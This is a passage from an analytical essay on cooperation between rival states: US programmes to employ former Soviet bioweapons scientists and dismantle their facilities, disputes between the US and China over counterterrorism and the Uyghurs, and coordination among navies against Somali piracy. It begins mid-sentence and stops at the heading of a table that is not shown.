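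Ball concluded that "the programs work". If the grants caused the whole difference and the same difference held for biologists, the grants changed the minds of about 290 of the 2,200 recipients, at a cost of roughly $70,000 each. That would be a bargain if even one of the 290 would otherwise have helped a hostile state build a weapon.

The survey cannot show that the grants caused the difference, because scientists chose whether to apply and funders chose among them. People who already wanted to work with the West were probably more likely to get a grant and less likely to consider North Korea. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, and scientists who depended on Western money had a reason to give reassuring answers. It is also unclear how many of the scientists who said they were willing to go would actually have gone.

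One result was that scientists who had done weapons research were no more willing to move to a hostile state than those who had not. Paying the weapons scientists first still made sense, because their knowledge was more dangerous, but a programme limited to them would have missed many others who might have been tempted to move.

### Anthrax in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan

The clearest successes involved destroying things outside Russia. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, built in 1982, took over anthrax work from Sverdlovsk after the accident there. NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”* reports that Western experts estimated the plant could make 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months, but that it never went into full production.

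The United States first tried to convert the plant to making civilian goods. In 1994 the Pentagon and American companies put $5.8 million into the effort, but it failed because of bad management and poor infrastructure. In December 1996 the two governments agreed to dismantle the weapons equipment instead. By 2000 this had cost only about $4 million, and in 2006 the Pentagon demolished two of the old production buildings. American officials credited good relations with Kazakhstan and a formal agreement that set out the work.

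The Soviet army had buried tons of anthrax spores from its stockpile on Vozrozhdeniye Island, its old test site in the Aral Sea, and American experts found that some were still alive. By late 2001 the shrinking sea had joined the island to the mainland, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russia Announces Plans to Participate in Research on Vozrozhdeniye Island*, and after the September 11 attacks American officials worried that terrorists could reach the island. That October the United States and Uzbekistan agreed on a clean-up costing up to $6 million. It was to cover 11 burial pits and about 20 buildings, according to Bleek's *U.S. to Clean Up Soviet-Era Germ Warfare Site in Uzbekistan*.

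About a hundred people, most of them Uzbek labourers, spent up to three months there. Two members of the team described the work in a podcast from DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge. A plan to treat the soil in drums failed, so the workers dug trenches beside the pits, lined them with plastic and filled them with water and a chlorine disinfectant. They soaked the contaminated soil in this mixture for about a day, tested it and put it back. Every evening the team swabbed its members for anthrax. DTRA says the work eliminated more than 12 tons of anthrax.

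As in Project Sapphire, the host governments were not American rivals and did not want the weapons. Inspectors could also check whether the work was done by confirming that a production line was gone and testing soil for live spores.

### The closed military institutes

In Russia, the Americans gained at least some access to most of the civilian institutes but never entered the army's, at least four of which were still operating in 2000. The Pentagon had set aside $39 million to dismantle facilities in Russia as it had in Kazakhstan, but the Russian government had not signed the agreement needed to begin.

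Civilian institutes allowed access because their foreign funding depended on it. The army's institutes did not rely on American grants, so the Americans had little to offer in return for access. The generals who had directed the Soviet programme still led what Russia called defensive research, and inspections might have exposed what they had done before 1992. In 1999 Vladimir Putin denied that the Soviet programme had ever existed, according to NDU Press (2023), although Yeltsin had admitted it seven years earlier. After Putin's denial, inspections would also have risked contradicting him.

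The secrecy may have hidden a continuing weapons programme, or only past violations and ordinary military research. The US government came to suspect a continuing programme. In August 2020 it put three Russian institutes on a trade blacklist over alleged links to offensive biological work.

Even at the open institutes, nobody could prove that weapons work had ended. After years of visits, the Pentagon had "high confidence" that Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive research, but this judgement covered only what was happening there at the time. The best safeguard would have been to have American scientists work beside the Russians. That would have cost about $250,000 a year for each American and taken perhaps half the Pentagon's joint research budget. In 2000 Russia had not yet agreed to let Americans live and work at the institutes. American officials conceded that even their presence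 would not stop a Russian scientist from later taking new skills to a military laboratory.

The aid may also have preserved Russia's ability to make biological weapons. Institute directors told GAO that the grants helped them retain their core scientists. Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, believed that its leaders tolerated foreign grants for that reason. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) said that by supporting weapons institutes, the ISTC had probably undone whatever good it did. Another commentator replied that Russia and the United States were "not on the verge of war", so the help did not matter much. His reply fits Powell's view that relative gains become dangerous only when war is a real prospect, but the reply has become less convincing since Russia invaded Ukraine.

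By then Russia was preparing to leave the ISTC. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* blames the decision partly on the declining political influence of Russian scientists, who had been the centre's natural supporters.

### Public health laboratories

Outside Russia, American money increasingly went to laboratories that diagnose disease. The Pentagon wanted to move dangerous strains out of decaying Soviet buildings into a few secure ones, and to help doctors notice natural or deliberate outbreaks early. In Almaty, Kazakhstan, it paid for a $102 million laboratory to replace part of an old plague institute, as Popular Science's *Why The U.S. Is Building A High-Tech Bubonic Plague Lab In Kazakhstan* describes. The building cost about five times as much as all the research projects of 1994 to 1999. In Ukraine, the Pentagon and the Health Ministry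 signed an agreement in 2005 to secure germs in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and elsewhere. Georgia's Lugar Center, named after the senator, opened in Tbilisi in 2011.

These laboratories were probably good for public health, but they were easy to misrepresent. The American military had paid for buildings near Russia's borders in which scientists handled plague and anthrax. Russian officers also knew from Biopreparat that a civilian laboratory could hide a weapons programme.

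### Russia's accusations

In October 2018 Russia's Defence Ministry alleged that the Lugar Center was a cover for American biological weapons research and that dozens of people had died in drug tests there. Georgia and the United States denied the allegations. The next month Georgia let experts from other members of the Biological Weapons Convention visit the centre, and they reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work, but the accusations continued.

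Russia made similar claims about Ukraine after invading it in February 2022, and Chinese officials repeated them within weeks. On 8 March Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the Americans led all research in the Ukrainian laboratories. The Taipei Times (2022) noted that he gave no evidence. Xinhua's *U.S. must explain its bio-labs in Ukraine* (2022) reports that a Chinese military spokesman demanded later that month that the United States explain its alleged biological weapons research there. China had taken no part in the American programme, but by endorsing Russia's claims it made a dispute between Russia and the United States, two former partners, an issue between China and the United States as well.

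Russia then called a meeting of member states under Article V of the convention. At the meeting, held in Geneva in September 2022, the United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions. It ended without consensus, according to Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022). Russia next complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission to investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

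There is no credible evidence that the laboratories made weapons, but the convention had no inspectors who could examine them and report a finding that both sides would have to answer. Ukraine says the consultations did not confirm the accusations, while Russia says its questions remain unanswered. The lack of inspections helped Russia keep making an unfounded accusation, as it had earlier helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme.

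In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, lent support to the accusations by announcing that the United States had funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries and that powerful people had covered this up. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) alleged that some of the laboratories had done experiments that make germs more dangerous, but did not say that they made weapons. The funding was hardly secret, since a reporter had toured the Almaty construction site more than a decade earlier. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, found that the evidence consisted of four slides, two of them taken from a Russian disinformation briefing. Sputnik's *Ukraine’s Biolabs* (2026), from Russian state media, nevertheless presented the announcement as confirmation by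 American intelligence.

The dispute has also reached the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. By 18 August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on about 91% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia and Iran had raised the most persistent objections, and Russia wanted the draft to keep open its proposal on military laboratories overseas. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification and tried to delete a reference to the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which China supports. The final negotiating session was due to open on 7 December, and a conference in 2027 will consider the results.

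In its official position for 2025, Russia named an effective verification mechanism as a priority but insisted that members make all decisions by consensus, which would let any one of them block the mechanism. According to the Pandora Report, Russia is also building a maximum-containment laboratory at a military institute that has worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox.

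## 2001 to 2026: US–China counterterrorism and the break over Xinjiang

American and Russian officials argued about access and money, but they agreed that the warheads and anthrax they were guarding would be dangerous whoever stole them. Chinese and American officials agreed less about the threat when they began to fight terrorism together in 2001. Both governments opposed al-Qaeda, but they disagreed about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in north-western China. The Chinese government called many Uyghur activists terrorists, while Americans increasingly saw them as victims of persecution.

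### Talks, an FBI office and port inspections

On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for a resolution against terrorism. Later that month it voted for Resolution 1373, which required every state to act against terrorists and their money. Relations with the United States had been tense since April, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. President Jiang Zemin now promised George W. Bush cooperation, but told the British prime minister that any war needed conclusive evidence, specific targets and a role for the Security Council, where China has a veto.

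In December 2001 Francis Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, announced in Beijing that the United States and China would hold talks twice a year and set up a working group on terrorist finance. China also agreed to consider an FBI office at the US embassy, which the Americans had long wanted. It approved the office in February 2002, and the FBI's representative arrived that September (Shirley Kan, *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, Congressional Research Service, 2010).

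Under the Container Security Initiative, American customs officers checked cargo lists and inspected containers in foreign ports before ships left for the United States. China agreed to join in July 2003, but the American team in Shanghai did not start work until April 2005. Hong Kong, whose customs service Kan describes as more cooperative and efficient, had begun in 2002. In November 2005 China also agreed to install American equipment in its ports to detect radioactive material.

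China gave American commanders little help in the Afghan war. In April 2002 two of them said that China had provided no bases or overflight rights, though the United States had not asked for either, and that its intelligence was not specific enough. That December James Kelly, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said the two countries were sharing information "to an unprecedented extent". Both statements could be true if the countries had previously shared very little about terrorism. Kan judges that the cooperation was limited, and that it helped to stabilise relations but did not transform them.

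Besides the dispute over Xinjiang, Chinese leaders' fear of encirclement limited cooperation, because American forces were using bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which then consisted of China, Russia and four Central Asian states, called for a deadline for American forces to leave those bases. The war against the Taliban probably made China safer, since Uyghur militants had trained in Afghanistan, but it also brought American aircraft close to China's border.

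China accepted help more readily against a specific physical danger. It turned down Pentagon help with security for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, but the US Energy Department reportedly sent a team to help detect any radiological bomb.

### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

Many Uyghurs call their homeland East Turkestan, and some want it to be independent. In February 1997 Chinese forces violently suppressed Uyghur protests in the town of Yining, and later that month three bombs exploded on buses in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. After September 2001 Chinese officials began to present such violence as part of al-Qaeda's global campaign. According to a 2021 LSE review of Sean Roberts's *The War on the Uyghurs*, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused a Europe-based Uyghur advocacy group of colluding with international terrorists but gave no evidence.

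At first the United States resisted this account. In December 2001 Taylor acknowledged that some people from western China had joined terrorist activities in Afghanistan, but said the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. In August 2002 Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, announced in Beijing that the United States had listed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small group of Uyghur militants in Afghanistan, as a terrorist group. The listing froze any assets ETIM had in the United States. The next month the two countries, with Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan, persuaded the UN to list it too. In 2004 the State Department added ETIM to the Terrorist Exclusion List, which is used to keep foreigners linked to listed groups out of the United States.

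The American evidence against ETIM was weak. The US embassy in Beijing said the group had planned to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan, but no attack took place, and the Kyrgyz foreign minister's evidence was that a Uyghur had a map of embassies. The embassy in Beijing also blamed ETIM for 162 deaths and 440 injuries. Responsible Statecraft (2020) reports that embassy staff took these numbers from a Chinese government report. As Kan describes it, that report accused other groups along with ETIM, so even by the Chinese account ETIM was probably not responsible for all the casualties.

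Kan found other problems. No group calling itself ETIM had claimed an attack in the 1990s, and the earliest mention of the name she could find dated from 2000. The Chinese report described bombings in early 1998 that injured 11 people, although Xinjiang's leaders had said there were no major violent incidents that year. In December 2003 the Chinese police published their first list of wanted terrorists, which omitted ETIM's current leader and put his predecessor, Hasan Mahsum, at the top, even though Pakistani soldiers had killed Mahsum two months earlier.

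ETIM did exist, however, and its members had some contact with al-Qaeda. In 2004 its deputy leader said the group had sent militants trained in small arms and explosives into China. He also described a 1999 meeting with Osama bin Laden, after which bin Laden let some Uyghurs train in Afghanistan but did not support their fight against China. The US Treasury said in 2009 that Mahsum's successor, Abdul Haq, had belonged to al-Qaeda's consultative council in 2005.

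Most scholars who have studied ETIM think it was small and weak. Roberts, an anthropologist at George Washington University, concluded that ETIM and the related Turkistan Islamic Party were poorly funded and not directly responsible for any of the violence in Xinjiang, according to the magazine Bitter Winter. The journalist Emily Feng, whose 2026 book draws on about 60 interviews, describes ETIM in Afghanistan as a loose network of scattered fighters, according to Syria in Transition's *The Uyghurs who went to war*. Martin Wayne's 2008 book *China's War on Terrorism*, however, argues that China faced a real threat of insurgency. These views are compatible, because Uyghurs inside Xinjiang could have been ready to fight without orders from Afghanistan.

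Critics suspected that the United States had listed ETIM in return for Chinese support. Bush received Jiang at his Texas ranch two months after the announcement, and Armitage had mentioned American gratitude for China's help at the Security Council. Kelly insisted that the listing was made on American evidence and "not as a concession to the PRC". The timing and the borrowed casualty figures make a political motive likely, but they do not prove an explicit deal. Any deal had limits, since China later named three other Uyghur organisations as terrorist groups and the United States refused to list any of them.

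### The Uyghurs at Guantánamo

In late 2001 at least 18 Uyghurs fled from Afghanistan to Pakistan, where local people lured them into a mosque and handed them to the American military. The United States took 22 Uyghurs in all to its prison at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. By late 2003, according to press reports that Kan cites, the Pentagon had decided it could release 15 of them: five who had been in the wrong place at the wrong time, and ten low-risk detainees whose enemy was the Chinese government.

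The United States let Chinese officials question the men at Guantánamo in September 2002, a month after the ETIM listing. Amnesty International alleged that the officials threatened them. In 2008 the Justice Department's inspector general told Congress that American interrogators had woken the detainees every 15 minutes the night before Chinese officials questioned them. The detainees said that the Americans also gave the Chinese officials files on them and their families. If so, sharing intelligence put their relatives in Xinjiang at risk.

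China demanded that the United States hand over the men as suspected terrorists. The United States refused because they might face torture or execution in China, and asked more than 100 countries to take them instead. Albania accepted five in 2006 and rejected a Chinese request to extradite them.

In June 2008 an American appeals court reviewed the government's claim that one detainee, Huzaifa Parhat, was an enemy combatant because of his links to ETIM. The judges found too little evidence that ETIM was associated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Key claims came from classified documents that did not identify their sources, and Parhat argued that several of those claims had come from the Chinese government. That September the Justice Department stopped treating the 17 remaining Uyghurs as enemy combatants.

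A judge ordered the Uyghur detainees released into the United States, but a higher court reversed the order, and Congress banned spending on any such release. Bermuda then took four men, Palau six and Switzerland two, leaving five at Guantánamo in July 2010. Chinese officials had some grounds for complaining of double standards. The Pentagon still said in 2008 that many of the detainees had trained at an ETIM camp, and the United States itself called ETIM a terrorist group. But returning the men to China would have violated American policy against sending prisoners to countries where they would face mistreatment.

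### From the Urumqi riots to mass detention

In June 2009, Han Chinese workers at a factory in southern China attacked Uyghur migrants after a false rumour of rape. Uyghurs protested in Urumqi on 5 July, and the police response set off days of violence between Uyghurs and Han. Chinese officials counted 192 dead, about two-thirds of them Han, while Uyghur advocates say thousands of Uyghurs may have died. The government blamed Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur exile leader in Washington whom Bush had received at the White House the previous summer, but she denied any role.

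Later that month, President Barack Obama still asked China to continue sharing intelligence, while urging it to protect minorities. In December, Cambodia sent 20 Uyghur asylum seekers back to China, granting a request that China described as counterterrorism. The United States had objected to the return, and it punished Cambodia by suspending a delivery of 200 military trucks and trailers.

The violence later spread beyond Xinjiang. In October 2013 attackers drove a car into pedestrians at Tiananmen Square in Beijing and killed two tourists. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and in May bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi. These attacks on civilians were terrorism by almost any definition, so China had a much stronger case than in 2002. In *Should the U.S. Cooperate with China on Terrorism?*, Bernstein (2014) thought the two countries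 should cooperate but doubted that they could, because China treated almost all dissent in Xinjiang as terrorism. After the Islamic State attacked Paris in 2015, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the fight against ETIM to become an important part of the international fight against terrorism (ChinaFile, *Is China a Credible Partner in Fighting Terror?*, 2015).

In 2017 Chinese authorities began sending Uyghurs to "reeducation camps". Estimates of the number detained range from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. The government defends the camps as necessary to combat radicalisation. In July 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary and its police. Any joint work against Uyghur militants would have had to involve those police. In 2021 the United States called China's campaign a genocide.

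Roberts argues in Axios' *The U.S. war on terror made life worse for China's Uighurs* (2020) that the American listing of 2002 contributed to this outcome by setting a precedent for viewing Uyghurs in terms of global terrorism, which China later used to justify its crackdown. The listing probably mattered more as a justification than as a cause, since Chinese forces had been suppressing Uyghur protests before 2001 and the mass detentions began 15 years after Armitage's announcement. But it made it harder for the United States to object when China used the same label.

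### The delisting of 2020

On 20 October 2020 US secretary of state Mike Pompeo signed an order revoking ETIM's designation as a terrorist organisation. Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* quotes the order, which the government published on 5 November. The State Department explained that for more than a decade there had been "no credible evidence that ETIM continues to exist". Chinese officials accused the United States of a "two-faced approach" to terrorism, according to the American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists*.

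The Federal Register notice, as cited in AILA's *DOS Revokes Designation of ETIM as a Foreign Terrorist Organization* (2020), concerned only the listing under immigration law. AILA's headline is wrong, because ETIM had never been on the separate list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. The notice did not cite the executive order under which the United States froze the group's assets in 2002. The UN, Britain and Japan kept ETIM on their own lists.

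Whether ETIM still existed in 2020 depended partly on which militants the name covered. The Turkistan Islamic Party (TIP), which according to Kan is apparently the same group under another name, then had thousands of men fighting in Syria. The American explanation makes sense if ETIM was only the network in Afghanistan. The Chinese government regards all these militants as one movement under Abdul Haq.

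### Uyghur soldiers in Syria

Uyghurs began moving to northern Syria in 2012. In Michigan Public's *The foreign fighters who helped topple Assad* (2026), most of those interviewed said the events of July 2009 had persuaded them to take up arms. In late 2024, Uyghur fighters helped Ahmed al-Sharaa, the leader of the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, overthrow President Bashar al-Assad. Sharaa's government then planned to bring some 3,500 foreign fighters, mainly Uyghurs, into its army.

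The United States accepted the plan, according to Al Arabiya's *US gives nod to Syria* (2025). Thomas Barrack, the American envoy, argued that keeping the fighters inside a state project was better than excluding them, StratNews Global reported. China feared that the fighters would eventually turn against China. Chatham House's *Why China is hesitant to support Syria's new government* (2025) notes that in December 2024 the TIP had declared that its main mission was to liberate Xinjiang's Muslims. Chatham House also cites reports that the United States partly wanted to limit Chinese influence in Syria, which would mean that a group China considered terrorist had become useful to its rival.

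In November 2025 the United States asked the Security Council to lift its terrorism sanctions on Sharaa. China was the only one of the 15 members not to vote in favour. *UN Lifts Terrorism Sanctions on Syria's Sharaa* reports that an earlier American draft would also have lifted sanctions on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, and that China objected because of the group's ties to the TIP. In his *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN* (Fu, 2025), Ambassador Fu Cong accused the resolution's sponsor of serving "its own political agenda", but welcomed a demand that Syria deal with foreign fighters, among whom he included "the ETIM members in Syria". UN News (2025) reported that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, praised Syria's new government for working on its counterterrorism commitments.

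Independent specialists have found little support for China's claim that the fighters in Syria direct violence in China. Edmund Fitton-Brown, who coordinated the UN's sanctions monitors until 2022, told Michigan Public that even China had never shown him a specific link between a militant abroad and an attacker in China. His successor said he had no clear answer on whether the fighters in Syria take orders from Abdul Haq, because governments had given him conflicting reports. The fighters deny attacking Chinese civilians, but some hope to raise an army that could one day seize Xinjiang, which gives China a reason to worry about them even if they have not yet attacked it.

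China has since pressed Syria directly. Intelligence Online's *Entre Pékin et Damas, un bras de fer feutré* (2026) reports that China has quietly made investment conditional on limits to the rights of Syria's roughly 20,000 Uyghurs.

### A common enemy in Afghanistan

The Islamic State would be an easier target for cooperation, because both governments consider it a terrorist group and it threatens both countries. The group's spokesman listed China among its enemies in 2014, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Historical Evolution of the Islamic State's Anti-China Propaganda*. On 19 January 2026, a suicide bomber killed at least seven people at a Chinese restaurant in Kabul. *Why Is Islamic State Targeting Chinese Citizens In Afghanistan?* reports that Islamic State Khorasan, the group's Afghan branch, claimed the attack and said it was targeting Chinese citizens because of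 Beijing's policies in Xinjiang.

The two governments might still disagree about how to counter the Islamic State. American critics could argue that Chinese repression helps the group recruit, while Chinese officials would probably treat that argument as an excuse for terrorism. But the governments could exchange warnings about particular plots without settling that dispute.

Xi Jinping offered an opening for renewed contact at his May 2026 summit with Donald Trump, when he included law enforcement among the areas where the two countries should expand exchanges, Asia Times reported. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) includes AI and healthcare among the subjects for cooperation, and not terrorism. China has also been building its own counterterrorism network. In August 2026 it brought about 100 officials and scholars from 24 countries and regional organisations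 to a seminar in Yining, according to China Daily's *Seminar stresses intl cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026). Chinese forces had crushed Uyghur protests in the town in 1997.

### Who counts as a terrorist

The table compares how China, the United States and the UN have treated five organisations.

| | China | United States | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda | Terrorist | Terrorist | Listed |
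| Islamic State | Terrorist | Terrorist | Listed |
| ETIM | Terrorist | Listed in 2002, removed from one list in 2020 | Listed |
| TIP fighters in Syria | Terrorist, as part of ETIM | Accepted their entry into Syria's army | Monitors uncertain about their link to ETIM's leader |
| World Uyghur Youth Congress | Terrorist | Never listed | Never listed |

The two governments agreed about the groups that most concerned the United States but not about those that most concerned China. As a result, each saw the other's help as selective, and a shared fear of "terrorism" was less of a common interest than it had appeared in 2001.

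Part of the trouble was that the two governments defined terrorism differently. American agencies reserved the word for premeditated political violence against noncombatants by non-state groups. Chinese officials combined terrorism with separatism and extremism as "three evil forces", which allowed them to pursue people who had used no violence. Chinese officials also applied the word unevenly. When bombs on two buses in Kunming killed two people shortly before the 2008 Olympics, the police called it sabotage, and the government rejected a TIP leader's claim of responsibility. The Americans were not entirely consistent either. They counted an attack that killed 16 paramilitary border guards in Kashgar that August as terrorism, although the victims were not ordinary civilians.

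General statements have not solved this problem. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 the Council called on states to cooperate against terrorists' use of new technologies. China and the United States can both support such wording because each can apply it to its own list of terrorists.

The United States and China cooperated more easily when they defined the threat as a specific object or act. Customs officers in Shanghai could search a container for a bomb even if the two governments disagreed about Xinjiang. A definition of terrorism limited to deliberate attacks on civilians would have covered the Kunming stabbings but not Rebiya Kadeer's advocacy. The Chinese government might have rejected that definition because it wanted help against separatists as well as bombers.

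Even if the two countries had agreed on a definition, they would still have disputed the evidence. In January 2007 Chinese police said they had killed 18 terrorists at an ETIM training camp near the Pakistani border. Five months later a senior FBI official visiting Beijing said the bureau was still assessing whether China's claims about the terrorist threat were valid. Laboratories could test Soviet smallpox vaccine without having to trust the Soviet government, but the FBI had no comparable way to check who had died at the camp or what they had been planning.

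## 2008 to 2026: Chinese, Russian and Western navies against Somali piracy

From late 2008, Chinese, Russian, Indian, Japanese and Western warships worked against Somali pirates in the same waters. They had no joint command and relied mostly on deconfliction, which means sharing enough about movements and plans to avoid getting in each other's way. The United States and China never had to argue about who counted as a pirate, because both governments saw armed men who boarded merchant ships and demanded ransoms as criminals.

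### How the piracy worked

In *Somali Pirates Are Back*, Lefevre (2026) describes how the pirates operated when he was an intelligence officer at NATO's maritime headquarters. Several armed men left the Somali coast in a small, fast skiff and seized a fishing or trading dhow to use as a mother ship. They then took the dhow out to the shipping lanes to look for a valuable, poorly protected vessel. According to a Chinese account translated by Erickson and Strange (2013) in *Chinese Antipiracy Operations in the Gulf of Aden*, pirates needed only 15 minutes to throw up their hooks and climb aboard.

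The pirates then took the ship to the Somali coast, usually to the self-governing region of Puntland, and anchored it while negotiators bargained with the owner. Investors paid for the attacks, and other Somalis guarded the ships and fed the crews. Within a year of Lefevre's arrival in 2010, pirates were holding 32 vessels and 736 hostages.

The Gulf of Aden lies on the Suez Canal route between Asia and Europe. Erickson and Strange quote a Chinese transport official who said the voyage from China to Europe took 18 days through the canal and 24 around Africa. China's trade with Europe was worth $350 billion in 2007, and more than 90% of it went by sea. Lefevre cites estimates that piracy cost the shipping industry $6–7 billion a year at its peak, including guards, insurance, extra fuel and detours.

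International law lets any navy seize pirates on the high seas, but not in another country's territorial waters, which is where the Somali pirates took their captured ships. In June 2008 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1816, which let states working with Somalia's transitional government enter those waters to fight piracy. Resolution 1846 extended the permission that December, and Resolution 1851 added operations on land. The Council kept renewing the permission until it lapsed in 2022. China wanted more than the resolutions, and according to *Parallel Progress, Positive Potential* (Erickson and Strange, 2013), it also obtained an explicit invitation from Somalia's ambassador.

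### Three coalitions and the independents

The European Union began Operation Atalanta in December 2008, mainly to protect World Food Programme ships carrying food to Somalia. NATO ran Operation Ocean Shield. The Combined Maritime Forces, a US-led coalition based in Bahrain, ran Combined Task Force 151. In 2013 the three together had about nine warships on duty at any time and flew more than 90 patrols a month.

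Other countries, including Iran, sent ships but kept them under national command. China sent its first three in December 2008, and their commander, Admiral Du Jingcheng, said he would "not accept the command of other countries" but was eager to exchange information. The Diplomat's *China and the International Antipiracy Effort* (2013), also by Erickson and Strange, reports that Japan usually had two warships in the area, and Russia and India one each.

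The independent navies mostly escorted groups of merchant ships, while the coalitions patrolled zones. An escort gives better protection to the ships beside it, but a patrol can help any ship in its zone. China at first escorted only vessels registered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan. It later accepted others, and by 2013 nearly 60% of the ships it had escorted were foreign. Chinese commanders were more cautious about attacking pirates. When the first Chinese warships left, a Chinese newspaper said the navy would not go looking for hijacked vessels to rescue.

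### Coordination without joint command

In 2009 the coalitions marked out the Internationally Recommended Transit Corridor, a set of lanes through the Gulf of Aden, and asked merchant ships to use it. Ships reported their speed, crew and freeboard (the height of the deck above the water) so the navies could watch those that pirates could board most easily. Captain Paul Chivers, Atalanta's chief of staff, explained this in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Chief of Staff of European Union Anti-Piracy Operation* (2010) and said the corridor needed at least six warships.

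In 2009 China proposed dividing the Gulf of Aden into zones, with one navy responsible for each, but the other navies never adopted the plan. China instead moved its convoy route five miles north so that its escorts would not duplicate coalition patrols.

The independent navies also coordinated their escort schedules. Early in 2012 China, India and Japan began taking turns as the "reference navy" for three months at a time, according to MarineLink's *Piracy* (2012). The reference navy announced its schedule in advance so the other two could plan theirs around it. China had an unresolved border dispute with India and was quarrelling with Japan over islands, but the escort schedules had no bearing on either dispute.

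Naval officers settled most of these arrangements at the Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE) meetings in Bahrain. The coalitions started the meetings in December 2008, and by September 2009 officers from 26 countries were attending, according to EU NAVFOR, the EU's naval force. SHADE could not give orders. A Chinese colonel attended all of the first 27 meetings.

The navies also needed a way to communicate at sea. The Combined Maritime Forces used CENTRIXS, a classified American network, but only members could use it, and China and Russia did not want American communications equipment on their warships. The EU offered Mercury, an encrypted web-based system that let all SHADE participants exchange messages in real time. The Chinese navy adopted it quickly and reportedly announced in four languages that it wished to take part.

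The Diplomat points out that Mercury also let Chinese officers study the procedures and code words of Western navies. Leaks like this can end cooperation between rivals, but this one was probably small because the coalition kept its most sensitive messages on CENTRIXS.

The arrangements worked best for simple tasks. In September 2012 the Chinese frigate *Yiyang* put off a supply stop and spent 20 hours helping an American container ship with engine trouble. In July 2013 a Chinese destroyer escorted a UN relief ship part of the way, then handed it over to an Italian warship. The EU failed to persuade the Chinese to adopt compatible methods of refuelling at sea. Russia offered to fill gaps in the coalitions' patrols if it had 90 days' notice, but by late 2013 nothing had come of the offer.

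Deconfliction was enough for fighting pirates because each navy's patrols mostly helped regardless of what the others did. A Chinese escort protected the ships in its convoy even if the Americans did nothing, so China did not need much confidence in the Americans before acting. This makes piracy an easier problem than a weakest-link one, in which one country's failure can undo the efforts of the rest. SHADE deserves only part of the credit for what China did, since China would probably have escorted its own ships anyway. The meetings mainly helped the navies use their ships more efficiently.

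### China's bid to co-chair

The EU and the Combined Maritime Forces co-chaired the SHADE meetings. In November 2009 the Chinese military invited the coalitions, India, Russia and Japan to Beijing, where it proposed rotating the chair and offered to take a turn. MarineLink's *EU NAVFOR, PLA Anti-Piracy Cooperation* (2009) reports that the EU delegation supported the proposal, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Priorities and Challenges in China's Naval Deployment in the Horn of Africa* reports that the Combined Maritime Forces did too.

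To be eligible for the chair, a country had to keep ships permanently available for tasks in the transit corridor. In January 2010 China agreed to station a warship there, covering a stretch of 60 nautical miles, according to Baird Maritime's *China to send naval ship to help anti-piracy patrol mission*. Chivers said the corridor needed six ships. He called China's decision "extremely good news" because it would free other ships for the Somali basin, the open ocean east of Somalia, where pirates were more active than ever. He also thought it would make China eligible for the chair. India objected to the rule, arguing that work elsewhere in the Indian Ocean should count too, according to the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia's *Chairman's Conclusions* (2010).

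China did not get the chair, and by late 2013 no independent navy had ever held it. The reason is unclear, since China had by then assigned a ship to help watch the corridor. The rule required ships "available for task allocation", which was hard to reconcile with Du's refusal to take foreign orders. Western officers may also have disliked giving a single country a position that had belonged to coalitions. The failure did little visible harm, because Chinese officers kept attending the meetings and China could still decide what its ships did.

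### Joint exercises

China and the United States also trained together, although this was more fragile than the SHADE meetings. China apparently cancelled an exercise planned for 2011. In September 2012 the *Yiyang* and the American destroyer *Winston S. Churchill* held the first joint exercise, in which a mixed team boarded a ship standing in for a hijacked vessel and captured the mock pirates. In August 2013 the destroyers *Mason* and *Harbin* held a larger exercise off Yemen, with live fire, special forces and a simulated medical emergency.

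These exercises attracted more publicity than SHADE, but Erickson and Strange argue in *Pragmatic Partners, the Unsung Story of U.S.-China Anti-Piracy Coordination* that they were less valuable because they depended too much on wider US-China relations. The cancellation in 2011 supports this view, since the SHADE meetings continued that year. The exercises did give American and Chinese sailors direct contact, which was otherwise rare. Erickson and Strange list 20 meetings between Chinese and coalition commanders from late 2009 to mid-2013. Ten were with NATO, six with the EU and only four with Task Force 151, whose commander was usually not American.

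### Why the attacks fell

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), an industry body that collects reports from ships, has counted attacks since 1991. The table uses its figures for Somali pirates, as reported by Claims Journal (2012), Seatrade Maritime News and Digital Journal.

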